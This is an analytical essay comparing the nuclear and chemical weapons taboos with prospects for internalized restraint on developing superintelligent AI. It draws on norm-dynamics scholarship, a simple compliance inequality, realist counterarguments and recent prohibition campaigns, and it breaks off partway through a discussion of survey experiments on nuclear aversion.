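# Obstacles to internalized restraint on AI, compared with the nuclear and chemical weapons taboos

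## What it means for restraint to be internalized

Some states and companies hold back from dangerous technologies because they fear punishment, while others never consider using them. In 2013, Syria joined the body that oversees the worldwide ban on chemical weapons and agreed to give up its stockpiles. It did so under pressure from Russia and the United States and to avoid airstrikes, according to Arab News' *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. In a government that had internalized restraint, by contrast, ministers might never have asked for a briefing on nerve gas, and generals would find it odd if a colleague brought it up. Both governments would hold back under the threat of airstrikes, but only the second could be relied on to keep doing so once the threat lifted.

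Scholars of international politics would say that the second government has internalized the prohibition. People internalize a rule when they come to follow it from conviction or habit, so that their compliance no longer depends on anyone watching or punishing them. Many states have refrained from using nuclear and chemical weapons even when nobody could have punished them, and some scholars conclude that the prohibition has become part of how leaders think. Others attribute this restraint to fear and to the weapons' limited usefulness.

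AI restraint means deliberately not building, or not using, AI systems that someone could build. If it depends only on inspections and penalties, it will last only as long as they do.

### Norms, stigma and taboos

A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for a given kind of actor. The literature on weapons is mostly about states, but companies build most of the leading AI models, and a standard that shapes how a foreign ministry sees itself may mean little to a company.

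A norm can exist even when a powerful state does not follow it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, give the example of the United States, which insisted on keeping land mines in South Korea but kept explaining why it had to. Those explanations were evidence of a norm against mines, because a government that recognized no such norm would have had nothing to explain. States can also act in line with a norm without believing in it, so eighty-one years without a nuclear attack do not by themselves prove that anyone thinks such an attack wrong.

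Stigma is the disgrace attached to an object or act, and to those who own the object or commit the act. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that leaders sometimes follow norms because they want others to think well of them, and because they want to think well of themselves. Stigma can restrain a leader through either motive. Outsiders can use a leader's desire for approval only if they find out what the leader has done, but the desire for self-respect can restrain a leader even when nobody else would know.

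A taboo is an especially strong norm against something people see as dangerous and reject without weighing costs and benefits. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald applies the word to the first use of nuclear weapons. She points out that the prohibition concerns a danger and that people expect awful or uncertain consequences if anyone breaks it. It also has a bright line, so everyone can tell whether someone has crossed it. It is a taboo partly because people believe it is one. Political and military leaders were already using the word in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use.

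The nuclear taboo is still an odd one, because states may acquire the weapons and openly prepare to use them. Tannenwald contrasts this with the Hindu taboo on eating beef. The taboo also lacks the full backing of law. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons "generally" unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake.

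### How a norm takes hold

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people drive each stage, and each stage leaves different evidence.

Norms emerge because particular people push for them. After witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. While a norm is emerging, people argue about it openly, and campaigners often have to behave badly by the standards of their day, as the suffragettes did when they broke the windows of government buildings. Governments adopt the norm at this stage only under pressure at home. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without a strong push from its own suffrage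 organizations.

A cascade begins when enough states have adopted the norm that others start to copy them. The studies Finnemore and Sikkink review suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted it. It took more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, but some forty-eight more did so in the twenty years after 1930. The sign of a cascade is that governments adopt the norm without anyone at home demanding it, because they want legitimacy, esteem or a sense of belonging.

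Whether a norm spreads depends on which states adopt it as well as how many. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. In the campaign against land mines, France and Britain were critical because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A norm can still spread without every critical state, as the land mine norm did when the United States stayed out of the treaty.

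The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, shows how far the two measures can diverge. It outlaws possession of nuclear weapons, and allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) counts 75 states parties, more than a third of the world's states, and a further 26 signatories. But all nine nuclear-armed states remain outside, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports, and so do the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American weapons for protection. The norm against possession has passed its tipping point by number of states, but it has not begun to take hold among those that would have to disarm. A norm of AI restraint could face the same problem, because a handful of countries and companies build the most capable systems, and signatures from other countries would not bind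 them.

When people stop discussing a norm, it is a sign that the norm has reached the last stage. Few people now discuss whether slavery is useful or whether army medics deserve protection, and nobody earns praise for getting these questions right. Repetition helps to bring this about, as does professional training, which teaches doctors or soldiers what to value as well as what to do. In the nuclear case, Tannenwald similarly looks for governments that define their identity and interests in ways that take the taboo for granted. Some governments may have got much further than others.

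Finnemore and Sikkink concede, though, that internalized norms are hard to discern because nobody talks about them. Silence is evidence of internalized restraint only where the act would have brought a real advantage, so we can't infer anything about a landlocked country's morals from its silence about sinking merchant ships.

Many norms are never internalized. Many campaigners against slavery and for women's suffrage also organized a powerful temperance campaign, but it never reached a tipping point. Some scholars whom Finnemore and Sikkink cite think that clear, specific norms do better than ambiguous, complex ones, which is a worry for anyone trying to write a rule about AI.

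### A simple test of compliance

A short inequality helps to separate fear from conviction. Let *g* be what an actor would gain by breaking a rule, *p* the chance that others detect the breach, *F* the penalty if they do, and *s* the actor's own aversion to the act. Measure everything except *p* in the same units. Breaking the rule brings in *g*, and costs *s* plus an expected penalty of *p* times *F*. So the actor complies when

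*s* + *pF* ≥ *g*

Restraint is internalized when *s* alone is at least as large as *g*. The actor then complies even if detection is impossible or the penalty is zero. Stigma appears twice on the left-hand side, once as other people's disgust, which is part of *F* and depends on detection, and once as the actor's own shame, which is part of *s*.

The numbers in this example are invented. The penalty *F* is 40 throughout.

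| Situation | *s* | *p* | *pF* | *s* + *pF* | *g* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A, inspectors present | 3 | 0.20 | 8 | 11 | 10 | complies |
| State A, inspectors gone | 3 | 0.05 | 2 | 5 | 10 | breaks the rule |
| State B, no chance of detection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | complies |
| State B, same but a larger prize | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 15 | breaks the rule |

State A complies only while the chance of detection is at least (10 − 3)/40, or 17.5%. State B complies without inspectors until the gain from breaking the rule grows. Its scruples are as strong in the last row as in the one before, but they no longer outweigh the gain, and it would now take a 7.5% chance of detection to keep B compliant. Internalization is therefore always relative to the size of the gain. With AI, that gain could rise as the systems improve, so an aversion strong enough for one generation of models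 might fail at the next.

The table also shows why the historical record is hard to interpret. An observer who sees only the first and third rows sees two states complying and cannot tell which has internalized the restraint. The informative cases are those in which the gain was substantial and punishment unlikely. Tannenwald maintains that such cases exist, and that the taboo has restrained leaders even where deterrence did not operate. Deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, relies on *pF*. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the members of the nuclear ban treaty adopted a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a fallacy and voiced alarm at the increasing reliance on it.

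Scholars of taboos have a more basic objection to the inequality, which is that a true taboo stops people from making the calculation at all. Tannenwald writes that the inhibition on nuclear use has taken on a quality of "unthinkingness", and that norms of this kind change what actors want and who they take themselves to be, as well as their incentives. A leader who holds such a taboo never estimates *g*, so there is nothing for *s* to outweigh. Setting *s* to infinity does not fix the formula, because it still assumes that the leader makes the calculation before deciding.

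A leader with a strong aversion may leave records of somebody weighing the option and rejecting it, while a leader under a taboo leaves none. As the prize grows, an aversion gives way at some definite point. A taboo holds until somebody starts calculating, and it may be weak after that. Finnemore and Sikkink see no need to choose between norms and rational calculation in general, because the people who build norms are often highly strategic about it. The inequality is safest as a test of whether restraint would outlast its enforcement, since it poorly describes how leaders think.

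### Use, possession and development

A rule can forbid using a thing, having it, or making it, and AI restraint means something different in each case.

Under a rule about use, a government or company could own a very powerful model but would not let it control nuclear weapons, for example, or attack another country's power grid. It could still use the model for everything else. Under a rule about possession, nobody could keep a model above some level of ability, and anyone who had one would have to delete it. A rule about development would forbid training such a model. It might cover superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Each rule would require actors to give up more than the one before, and a rule about development would deprive them of harmless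 uses as well as harmful ones.

The chemical and nuclear weapons prohibitions differ in how far they cover development, possession and use. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers all three. According to *CWC Treaty Article I General Obligations*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, its members undertake never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. Chemistry World counts 193 parties, all of which have destroyed the stockpiles they declared, and four states that have not fully joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets five keep theirs pending disarmament, and a taboo discourages first use. A newer treaty bans the development, possession and use of nuclear weapons, but only for the states that have joined it.

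The nuclear taboo, the best-known example of internalized restraint, restrains only the use of nuclear weapons, and more than 12,000 warheads still exist. According to allAfrica, Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the nuclear ban treaty's review conference, called it incredible that states could keep these weapons forever and never use them, by design or by accident. South Africa voluntarily dismantled its own arsenal. Not building superintelligence would require more restraint than the nuclear taboo has ever produced, and the chemical weapons ban is the closer precedent.

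People who doubt that AI could follow either precedent point to four differences. AI involves no single act to forbid that is as distinct as a nuclear explosion. It is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity, and its civilian benefits may be too large for a lasting stigma to form. Progress is diffuse, so violations may be hard to see. Companies also compete to sell it, which could gradually weaken restraint. In terms of the inequality, an unclear act and diffuse progress lower *p*, large benefits keep *s* low and raise *g*, and competition raises *g* further for anyone who fears a rival will move first.

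## The view that taboos are made by politics and could be made for AI

All four doubts rest on the assumption that a technology's features determine whether people come to shun it. Constructivist political scientists think politics matters at least as much. On their account, nobody could have predicted the taboos on gas and atomic bombs by examining the weapons. People built those taboos over decades, against powerful opponents and with considerable luck. Several campaigners now hope to build one for superintelligence.

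### A ban on a weapon nobody had

The political scientist Richard Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, doubts that dying from poison gas is intrinsically worse than dying in other ways in war, which would be the obvious explanation for the stigma on gas. Soldiers of the First World War disagreed about how bad gas was. Wilfred Owen wrote a poem about the agony of a gas attack, but the soldiers in Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* dread tanks more than anything. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, adds that the strategist B. H. Liddell Hart survived a gas attack and later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organization, took much the same view.

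Price thinks gas stood out because diplomats had prohibited it before anyone could get used to it. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates agreed to ban shells that spread asphyxiating gases. They wanted to go home with some agreements, and it was easy to give up a weapon that no army had yet. The United States refused to join them. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) quotes an American delegate who had noticed a disposition to "attach odium" to his country's position, so a mild stigma was forming around gas shells before they existed.

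German troops still released chlorine at Ypres in 1915. The gas came from cylinders, and the declaration mentioned only shells. Germany argued that gas was no crueller than smashing men to pieces with howitzers, as Price and Tannenwald (1996) record in *Norms and Deterrence*. As the war went on, soldiers learned to protect themselves, and many grudgingly accepted gas as one more modern weapon.

Chemical manufacturers in America and Britain then exaggerated what gas could do in the next war because they wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments did the same because they wanted to avoid being closed in peacetime. The warnings backfired by frightening people into opposing gas. By December 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society was complaining that the feeling against gas came from hysteria and propaganda.

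At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and restricting only its use against cities. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, overrode them and proposed a complete ban. The other delegates accepted it because they thought it neither new nor important. The 1899 declaration had already set a precedent, and the ban would not stop anyone from preparing for chemical war. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, but diplomats reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Geneva conference had met to discuss the arms trade and decided that it had no authority to create a new rule about gas. It therefore announced that it was reaffirming the 1899 declaration, which delegates had accepted largely because they thought it insignificant.

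In the Second World War, Germany murdered people with gas in concentration camps and Japan used chemical weapons in China, but Germany and the Western Allies never used them against each other on the battlefield. Historians usually give three reasons: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and their publics felt revulsion, and their armies were not ready to use gas. Price and Tannenwald argue that revulsion helps explain the unreadiness, because it kept armies from adopting gas as standard equipment. Price accepts that fear of retaliation did most to restrain Hitler. People later forgot that reason. At a US Senate hearing in 1990 on Iraq's gas attacks, someone remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible if even Hitler had not used them, and Price notes that nobody in the room knew why he hadn't.

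For most of this history, the taboo protected some people better than others. The 1899 declaration applied only to wars among its signatories, which considered themselves the civilized states. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, it argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to be counted among them. Governments also reacted mildly when Iraq used gas in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which extended the ban from use to possession, opened for signature only in 1993.

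In 2013 a gas attack killed about 1,400 people in Syria. Both sides in the civil war denied using gas, and the outcry pushed Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Price concludes that the violation strengthened the taboo, because a norm can survive a breach if violators feel they must deny it and others refuse to accept it. He also points out that no country had taken meaningful action over 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons, and he accepts that the stigma on gas has helped make conventional weapons seem normal.

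### How the bomb failed to become ordinary

Americans felt little revulsion at the atomic bomb when it was new. Tannenwald reports that about 86% of Americans polled shortly after the war approved of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The US Air Force planned to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities in future wars, much as it had in Japan. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them".

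President Eisenhower's government tried to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary. "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo", Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council in October 1953. Later that month the government adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". It shipped small battlefield weapons to Europe, and Dulles argued in public that these need not cause vast destruction. Officials also kept peace groups under surveillance and withheld information about radiation. These efforts failed, and by August 1958 Eisenhower was telling his advisers that the new bombs were tremendously powerful but that world opinion was even more powerful.

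Tannenwald traces this defeat to four pathways by which the taboo developed. The best known is what she calls societal pressure. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council started a petition against the bomb, which 500 million people signed. After the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, a broader movement spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. Its members could point to radioactive strontium from the tests, which scientists had found in milk products. People began to think of the bomb less as a very large explosive and more as a poison. American officials had feared that comparison since 1945, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, tried to play down the evidence of radiation sickness.

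Tannenwald uses the term "normative power politics" for attempts to stigmatize a rival's best weapon. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army and the West relied more on nuclear weapons, so Moscow regularly proposed a ban on their use while building its own arsenal. American leaders dismissed the proposals as propaganda but still felt obliged to attend disarmament talks. Weaker states could apply the same pressure through the UN. In 1948 a UN commission grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological ones as "weapons of mass destruction". From 1961, non-aligned states used their majority in the General Assembly to pass resolutions that equated nuclear use with crimes against humanity. The United States and its NATO allies opposed a ban throughout.

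Some individual leaders also contributed to the nuclear taboo by restraining their governments out of conscience or military judgement. Harry Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki and later put the weapons under a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. In the 1960s Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretaries of defense and state, indicated that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first.

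The remaining pathway is repetition. Each crisis that ended without a nuclear attack made a later attack harder to justify, even when a shortage of bombs was the reason for holding back. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about the precedent that the Korean War had set. Tannenwald adds that the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

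These pathways can restrain a leader without changing what he believes. Eisenhower and Dulles did not share the taboo but complied because they feared what voters and allies would think, and Tannenwald says much the same of Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger. In terms of the inequality, those four faced a large *F* and had a small *s*. Rusk, by contrast, wrote that after a nuclear attack Americans "would have worn the mark of Cain". Some of the men who could have ordered an attack internalized the taboo years later than the public and a few officials, if at all.

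### Restraint when nobody could answer in kind

If the taboos have any force of their own, it should show in wars where the enemy could not retaliate in kind. Price and Tannenwald list many such cases of non-use. Their chemical cases include the Spanish Civil War, Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Their nuclear cases begin with the first ten years after 1945, when the United States had a virtual monopoly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea, Dien Bien Phu, and the islands of Quemoy and Matsu off the Chinese coast. Later cases include Israel's war with Egypt in 1973, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and the United States' war with Iraq in 1991. *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald's 2007 book, repeats another of their examples, Britain's war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands.

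Some of these cases are much better evidence than others. The Falklands War is weak evidence because Britain had almost nothing to gain from a nuclear attack in a war to recover islands where its own people lived. The Gulf War is better evidence, because some Americans publicly urged using small nuclear weapons on Iraqi troops in the desert, and one high-level official reportedly answered, "We just don't do things like that". But the coalition could do equivalent damage with conventional weapons, so the official was giving up little.

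The Pacific campaign against Japan is probably the best chemical case. Japanese soldiers had dug into caves and tunnels, American tests showed that gas would work against them, and the United States had no reason to fear retaliation. Brigadier General Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons" for attacking these positions. In terms of the inequality, *g* was high and *pF* was low, yet the Americans did not use gas. Price wonders whether this restraint would have lasted through another year or two of fighting, since Franklin Roosevelt personally detested gas and Truman apparently did not.

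Price and Tannenwald argue that nuclear and chemical weapons would have been used more without the taboos. They accept that chance, a shortage of bombs, doubts about military value and the opinions of allies also contributed to restraint, and they concede that the United States never faced a nuclear decision with its vital interests at stake. They also do not think that leaders had come to take the taboos entirely for granted. But they refuse to divide the credit between norms and other causes, since they think the other causes often mattered only because of the norm. For example, nobody looks for an alternative to the artillery shell, so the search for alternatives to nuclear weapons is evidence of a stigma.

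The point about artillery is fair, but it makes the taboo theory hard to refute. If a general says he had something better than gas, the theory's defenders can reply that he went looking for it because of the taboo. Scholars who credit fear and limited usefulness can also explain the same wars, since an enemy without nuclear weapons may have an ally who has them.

A survey experiment avoids part of this problem by varying one thing at a time. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes how David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked Americans to judge military strikes that differed in expected civilian deaths, chance of success and type of weapon. Respondents preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even if the mission was somewhat less likely to succeed. The type of weapon still affected their answers when deaths and chance of success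 were the same, so at least some people object to the category of weapon as well as to its effects. The experiment cannot show where the objection came from, because all the participants grew up with the taboos already in place.

### The campaign against superintelligence

Campaigners have taken up parts of this history for AI, and the restraint they want is on development.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories as politically far apart as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national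 security adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed as well. Several signatories also want faster work on AI tools for medicine and science. They would stigmatize one kind of AI and endorse the rest, much as the taboo on gas left other weapons acceptable.

They may not all have meant to support a taboo. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Anyone who agrees with Russell should drop the objection once somebody proves a system safe. Dulles tried a similar argument in 1957, when he wrote that new nuclear weapons could confine their destruction to chosen targets. He failed because by then people objected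 to all nuclear weapons, however small. If a prohibition on superintelligence makes an exception for safe systems, a company can invoke it by claiming to have solved the safety problem, an option Dulles did not have.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for human control of AI, wants governments to put the prohibition into law. The United States would ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement with other countries. Each member would make sure that nobody developed superintelligence on its territory, and the group would use export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence to deter outsiders from trying. Miotti thinks governments could enforce this now, because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers and very large data centers, but warns that better algorithms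 and chips might make monitoring impossible within a few years. Miotti replies to people who think the plan is politically hopeless that sceptics said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945.

In that reply, the absence of nuclear attacks counts as a success for non-proliferation, but a treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent possession as well as use. The plan also depends mostly on detection and penalties. If detection gets harder, as Miotti expects, only governments that have come to believe in the treaty will keep to it.

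Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a similar case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. He would have Britain prohibit superintelligence at home and then recruit other states. Browne and Miotti both maintain that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody could control. If every government believed this, *g* would be zero or less and nobody would need a taboo. But Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, which is on their side, concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from it. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence will see a large gain, so much of the campaign consists of convincing governments that they can't control it.

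Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, expects moral stigma to restrain AI in a way that laws alone could not. In 2023 he predicted that job losses, sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, and violence would set off a backlash that made AI research shameful. He thought two centuries of stories like *Frankenstein* had prepared the public for it. Researchers would leave for other well-paid computing jobs once their friends and families thought their work evil. Miller thinks they are especially vulnerable to stigma because they are used to prestige and have no experience of being hated. Investors would sell their shares, and banks, landlords and suppliers would turn AI companies away. Once AI was stigmatized, governments would find it much easier to agree on a ban, and ordinary people would help enforce it by reporting offenders.

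Miller's proposal comes closest of these to internalization, since it would change how researchers see themselves and would reach companies directly. His history is weaker. He says that the horrors of gas in the First World War made a ban fairly easy to negotiate, but the first ban came sixteen years before Ypres, and the later ones owed a lot to lobbyists and procedural accidents. His triggers also involve fairly limited systems, so a public furious about deepfakes might demand a law against deepfakes and leave superintelligence alone. Miller himself considers it an open question whether people can organize such instincts on a global scale.

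At the launch of his first encyclical in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and explained that the moment called for words capable of "awakening consciences", according to the Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*. His position is milder than the word "disarmed" suggests. Corre (2026) explains in *Magnifica humanitas* that disarming AI means removing it from the logic of domination. Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, holds that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral" either, because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it.

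Tannenwald describes a long contest between people who judged nuclear weapons by how a state used them and people who condemned the weapons themselves. The taboo formed because the second group won. Leo gives Catholics strong reasons to object to particular owners and uses of AI, but he does not go so far as to call it wrong to build a more capable system.

### Who would have to be persuaded

The United States, China and a few companies matter most because they could build superintelligence. Miotti would add their suppliers, chiefly TSMC, ASML and Nvidia. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines for making them, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs chips. A refusal by any of these could slow everyone else down.

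Proof of danger may not be enough to persuade the companies. Miotti notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has repeatedly called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and also describes OpenAI as a superintelligence research company.

China is a separate problem for an AI taboo. Asia Times describes the signatories of the calls for a ban as mostly Western, and contrasts their worries with the discussion in China. Price and Tannenwald think it was crucial that the nuclear taboo first developed in a democracy, where leaders had to care about public opinion. The Soviet Union did fight its war in Afghanistan as if it had no nuclear weapons, but Tannenwald cannot say how far its leaders shared the taboo. Miotti sees little interest in Washington in international cooperation of any kind.

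Of the four pathways, societal pressure is the most open today. In a poll Hardin reports, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll came from the same institute as the statement, so it deserves some caution. But the public has moved before its leaders in the past. By the mid-1950s, most Americans opposed the first use of nuclear weapons, while Dulles was still trying to make first use respectable.

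Some of the people who campaigned against nuclear weapons are now involved in efforts to restrain AI. *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity's Restraint* (Asagiri, 2026) describes a meeting at Assisi in October 2026 where religious leaders, disarmament campaigners and a Hiroshima survivor took part in forums on nuclear weapons and AI. The AI researcher Tiziana Catarci called there for a ban on weapons that decide to kill without meaningful human control, which is a rule about use. The movement is still small. Browne counts more than 800 prominent signatories to the superintelligence statement, compared with 500 million people who signed the 1950 petition.

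Hardly anyone is using normative power politics on AI. A country that was losing the race to superintelligence would have the same motive to denounce it as Moscow had to denounce the bomb, even if that country was also trying to build it. If Asia Times has described the Chinese discussion correctly, Beijing has not done this. Countries with no prospect of leading the race could play the part that the non-aligned states played on nuclear weapons. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have already called for binding limits, according to Miotti.

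Individual leaders have more room to act because so few people make the decisions. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. By June, the company had released a scaled-back version. Its restraint applied to the release of a model it had already built, which somewhat resembles Truman's decision to keep the bomb away from his generals while continuing to make more.

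Of the pathways to a taboo, repetition fits superintelligence worst. A tradition of not using nuclear weapons developed because states that had them fought wars without using them. While nobody can build superintelligence, its absence is not evidence of restraint. Once somebody can, the tradition would have to start with the first developer refusing to build it, and each competitor that caught up would have to refuse too.

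### What two successes can prove

The Hague declaration of 1899 looks like the best precedent for a ban on superintelligence, because it came before the weapon. But the delegates agreed so easily because they thought gas shells did not matter. Both the people trying to build superintelligence and the people who want to forbid it think it matters.

There is also a gap in the general argument. Price and Tannenwald may be right that people constructed both taboos, but it doesn't follow that people could construct one for anything they liked. The two scholars admit that they did not study cases in which no taboo formed. They mention a few possibilities, among them handguns, cigarettes, missiles and the machine gun, which the armies of the First World War would have done well to renounce together. They bring these up to show that nothing made the gas and nuclear taboos inevitable. The same examples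 ought to worry campaigners, because a taboo on any of them would have been useful, and none had appeared by 1996. (Cigarettes have become a good deal less respectable since.)

Suppose, hypothetically, that people had tried over the centuries to make forty kinds of weapon taboo and had succeeded with two. A scholar who studied only those two would correctly find persistence, politics and luck in both, but wouldn't learn that the success rate was only 5%.

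*What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* (Herzog, 2026) offers some candidates for the rest of the list. In 1139 a church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians because of the terrible injuries they caused, but European armies kept using them for centuries. Modern agreements against landmines, cluster munitions, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers have been more successful, though many states have not accepted them. Miller and the Pope both count to some degree on revulsion and religious authority, which were not enough to stop the use of crossbows.

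Dulles failed even with the world's most powerful government behind him, which suggests that politics alone can't settle how people see a weapon. One reason he lost is that his opponents could point to radioactive strontium from fallout in milk. Price and Tannenwald would not object to this, because they hold that facts about a weapon matter through the meaning people give them. But relying on such facts is difficult for campaigners against superintelligence, because they have to stigmatize something that doesn't exist yet. They may have no comparable evidence of harm unless something goes badly wrong.

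Instead, they have testimony from the industry. AI executives have spent years telling the public how powerful and dangerous their products could become, much as the gas lobby did after 1918. Browne complains in a commentary for RUSI that the executives now prefer to obscure the issue in the hope of avoiding regulation. The gas lobby also changed its message. By the autumn of 1926, officers of the US Chemical Warfare Service were playing down the danger they had advertised, but it was too late to undo the effect.

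A taboo on AI would have less time to form than the taboo on either weapon had. The nuclear taboo took about fifteen years to prevail in Washington, and Tannenwald thinks it had the chance to do so partly because nuclear weapons spread slowly. For chemical weapons, ninety-four years passed between the Hague declaration and a treaty against possession. By Miotti's own estimate, monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

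Governments could also learn from violations of the chemical taboo. They responded weakly to Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s, then wrote a stronger treaty, and responded much more firmly to Syria's. Tannenwald thinks even the nuclear taboo might survive a nuclear attack if other states reacted strongly enough. If Miotti and Browne are right about superintelligence, there may be nobody left who can react to the first successful violation. Governments would have to learn from smaller breaches, such as a company training a model above an agreed limit, but they have not yet agreed on a limit.

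## The view that weapons restraint rests on fear and low usefulness

Realists, who explain world politics by power and self-interest, can explain most of this history without appealing to a taboo. On their account, armies gave up gas because the wind could blow it back, masks made it less effective, and the enemy had plenty of it too. Governments refrained from using nuclear weapons because they rarely had a good target and because the enemy or one of its allies might have retaliated. In this view, states took moral credit for not using weapons they had little desire to use.

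Egypt fits this account well. President Gamal Abdel Nasser could not get nuclear weapons to match Israel's, so he renounced them and used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stigmatize Israel, as Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog recount in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026). He might have found the moral case against nuclear weapons less compelling if he had been able to get them.

Restraint based on low usefulness lasts until someone finds a use for the weapon, while restraint based on fear of retaliation lasts until the enemy can no longer retaliate or no longer seems willing to. Some scholars of deterrence add a longer-term fear that a nuclear attack today would set a precedent and make it easier for someone else to launch one later. Restraint based on this fear looks a lot like a taboo from the outside, since everyone keeps the same rule and protests when others threaten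 to break it, but it doesn't require anyone to think a nuclear attack is wrong.

Realists think that *s* is close to zero in the inequality *s* + *pF* ≥ *g*, and that restraint depends on *pF* and *g*.

### Telling prudence from conviction

The prudence and taboo accounts both predict that states will rarely use these weapons, so ordinary non-use can't decide between them. They disagree about what happens when a weapon becomes more useful and nobody can retaliate. If restraint is prudence, it should weaken steadily as the gain from using the weapon grows. If it is a taboo, people should refuse regardless of the gain, and they should object to the weapon itself even when another weapon would kill just as many. The Pacific campaign and the Gulf War leave much room for argument because historical cases seldom isolate usefulness, the risk of retaliation or the number of deaths, but survey researchers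 can vary each of these separately.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they would prefer conventional or nuclear missiles for a US strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory in Syria. Either kind would kill the same number of civilians. When both were equally likely to succeed, only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear missiles. When the conventional missiles were half as likely to succeed, about half did. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and mostly judged them by their military usefulness.

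By 2015, only 45% of Americans supported Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, far fewer than just after the war, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. But pollsters had never made people face Truman's choice between killing enemy civilians and losing many American soldiers, so the decline may not reflect a taboo. In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino tested this harder case by giving a representative sample a news story set in the present. As Stanford News (2017) describes it, Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war. The president can either order troops to march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 of them, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war.

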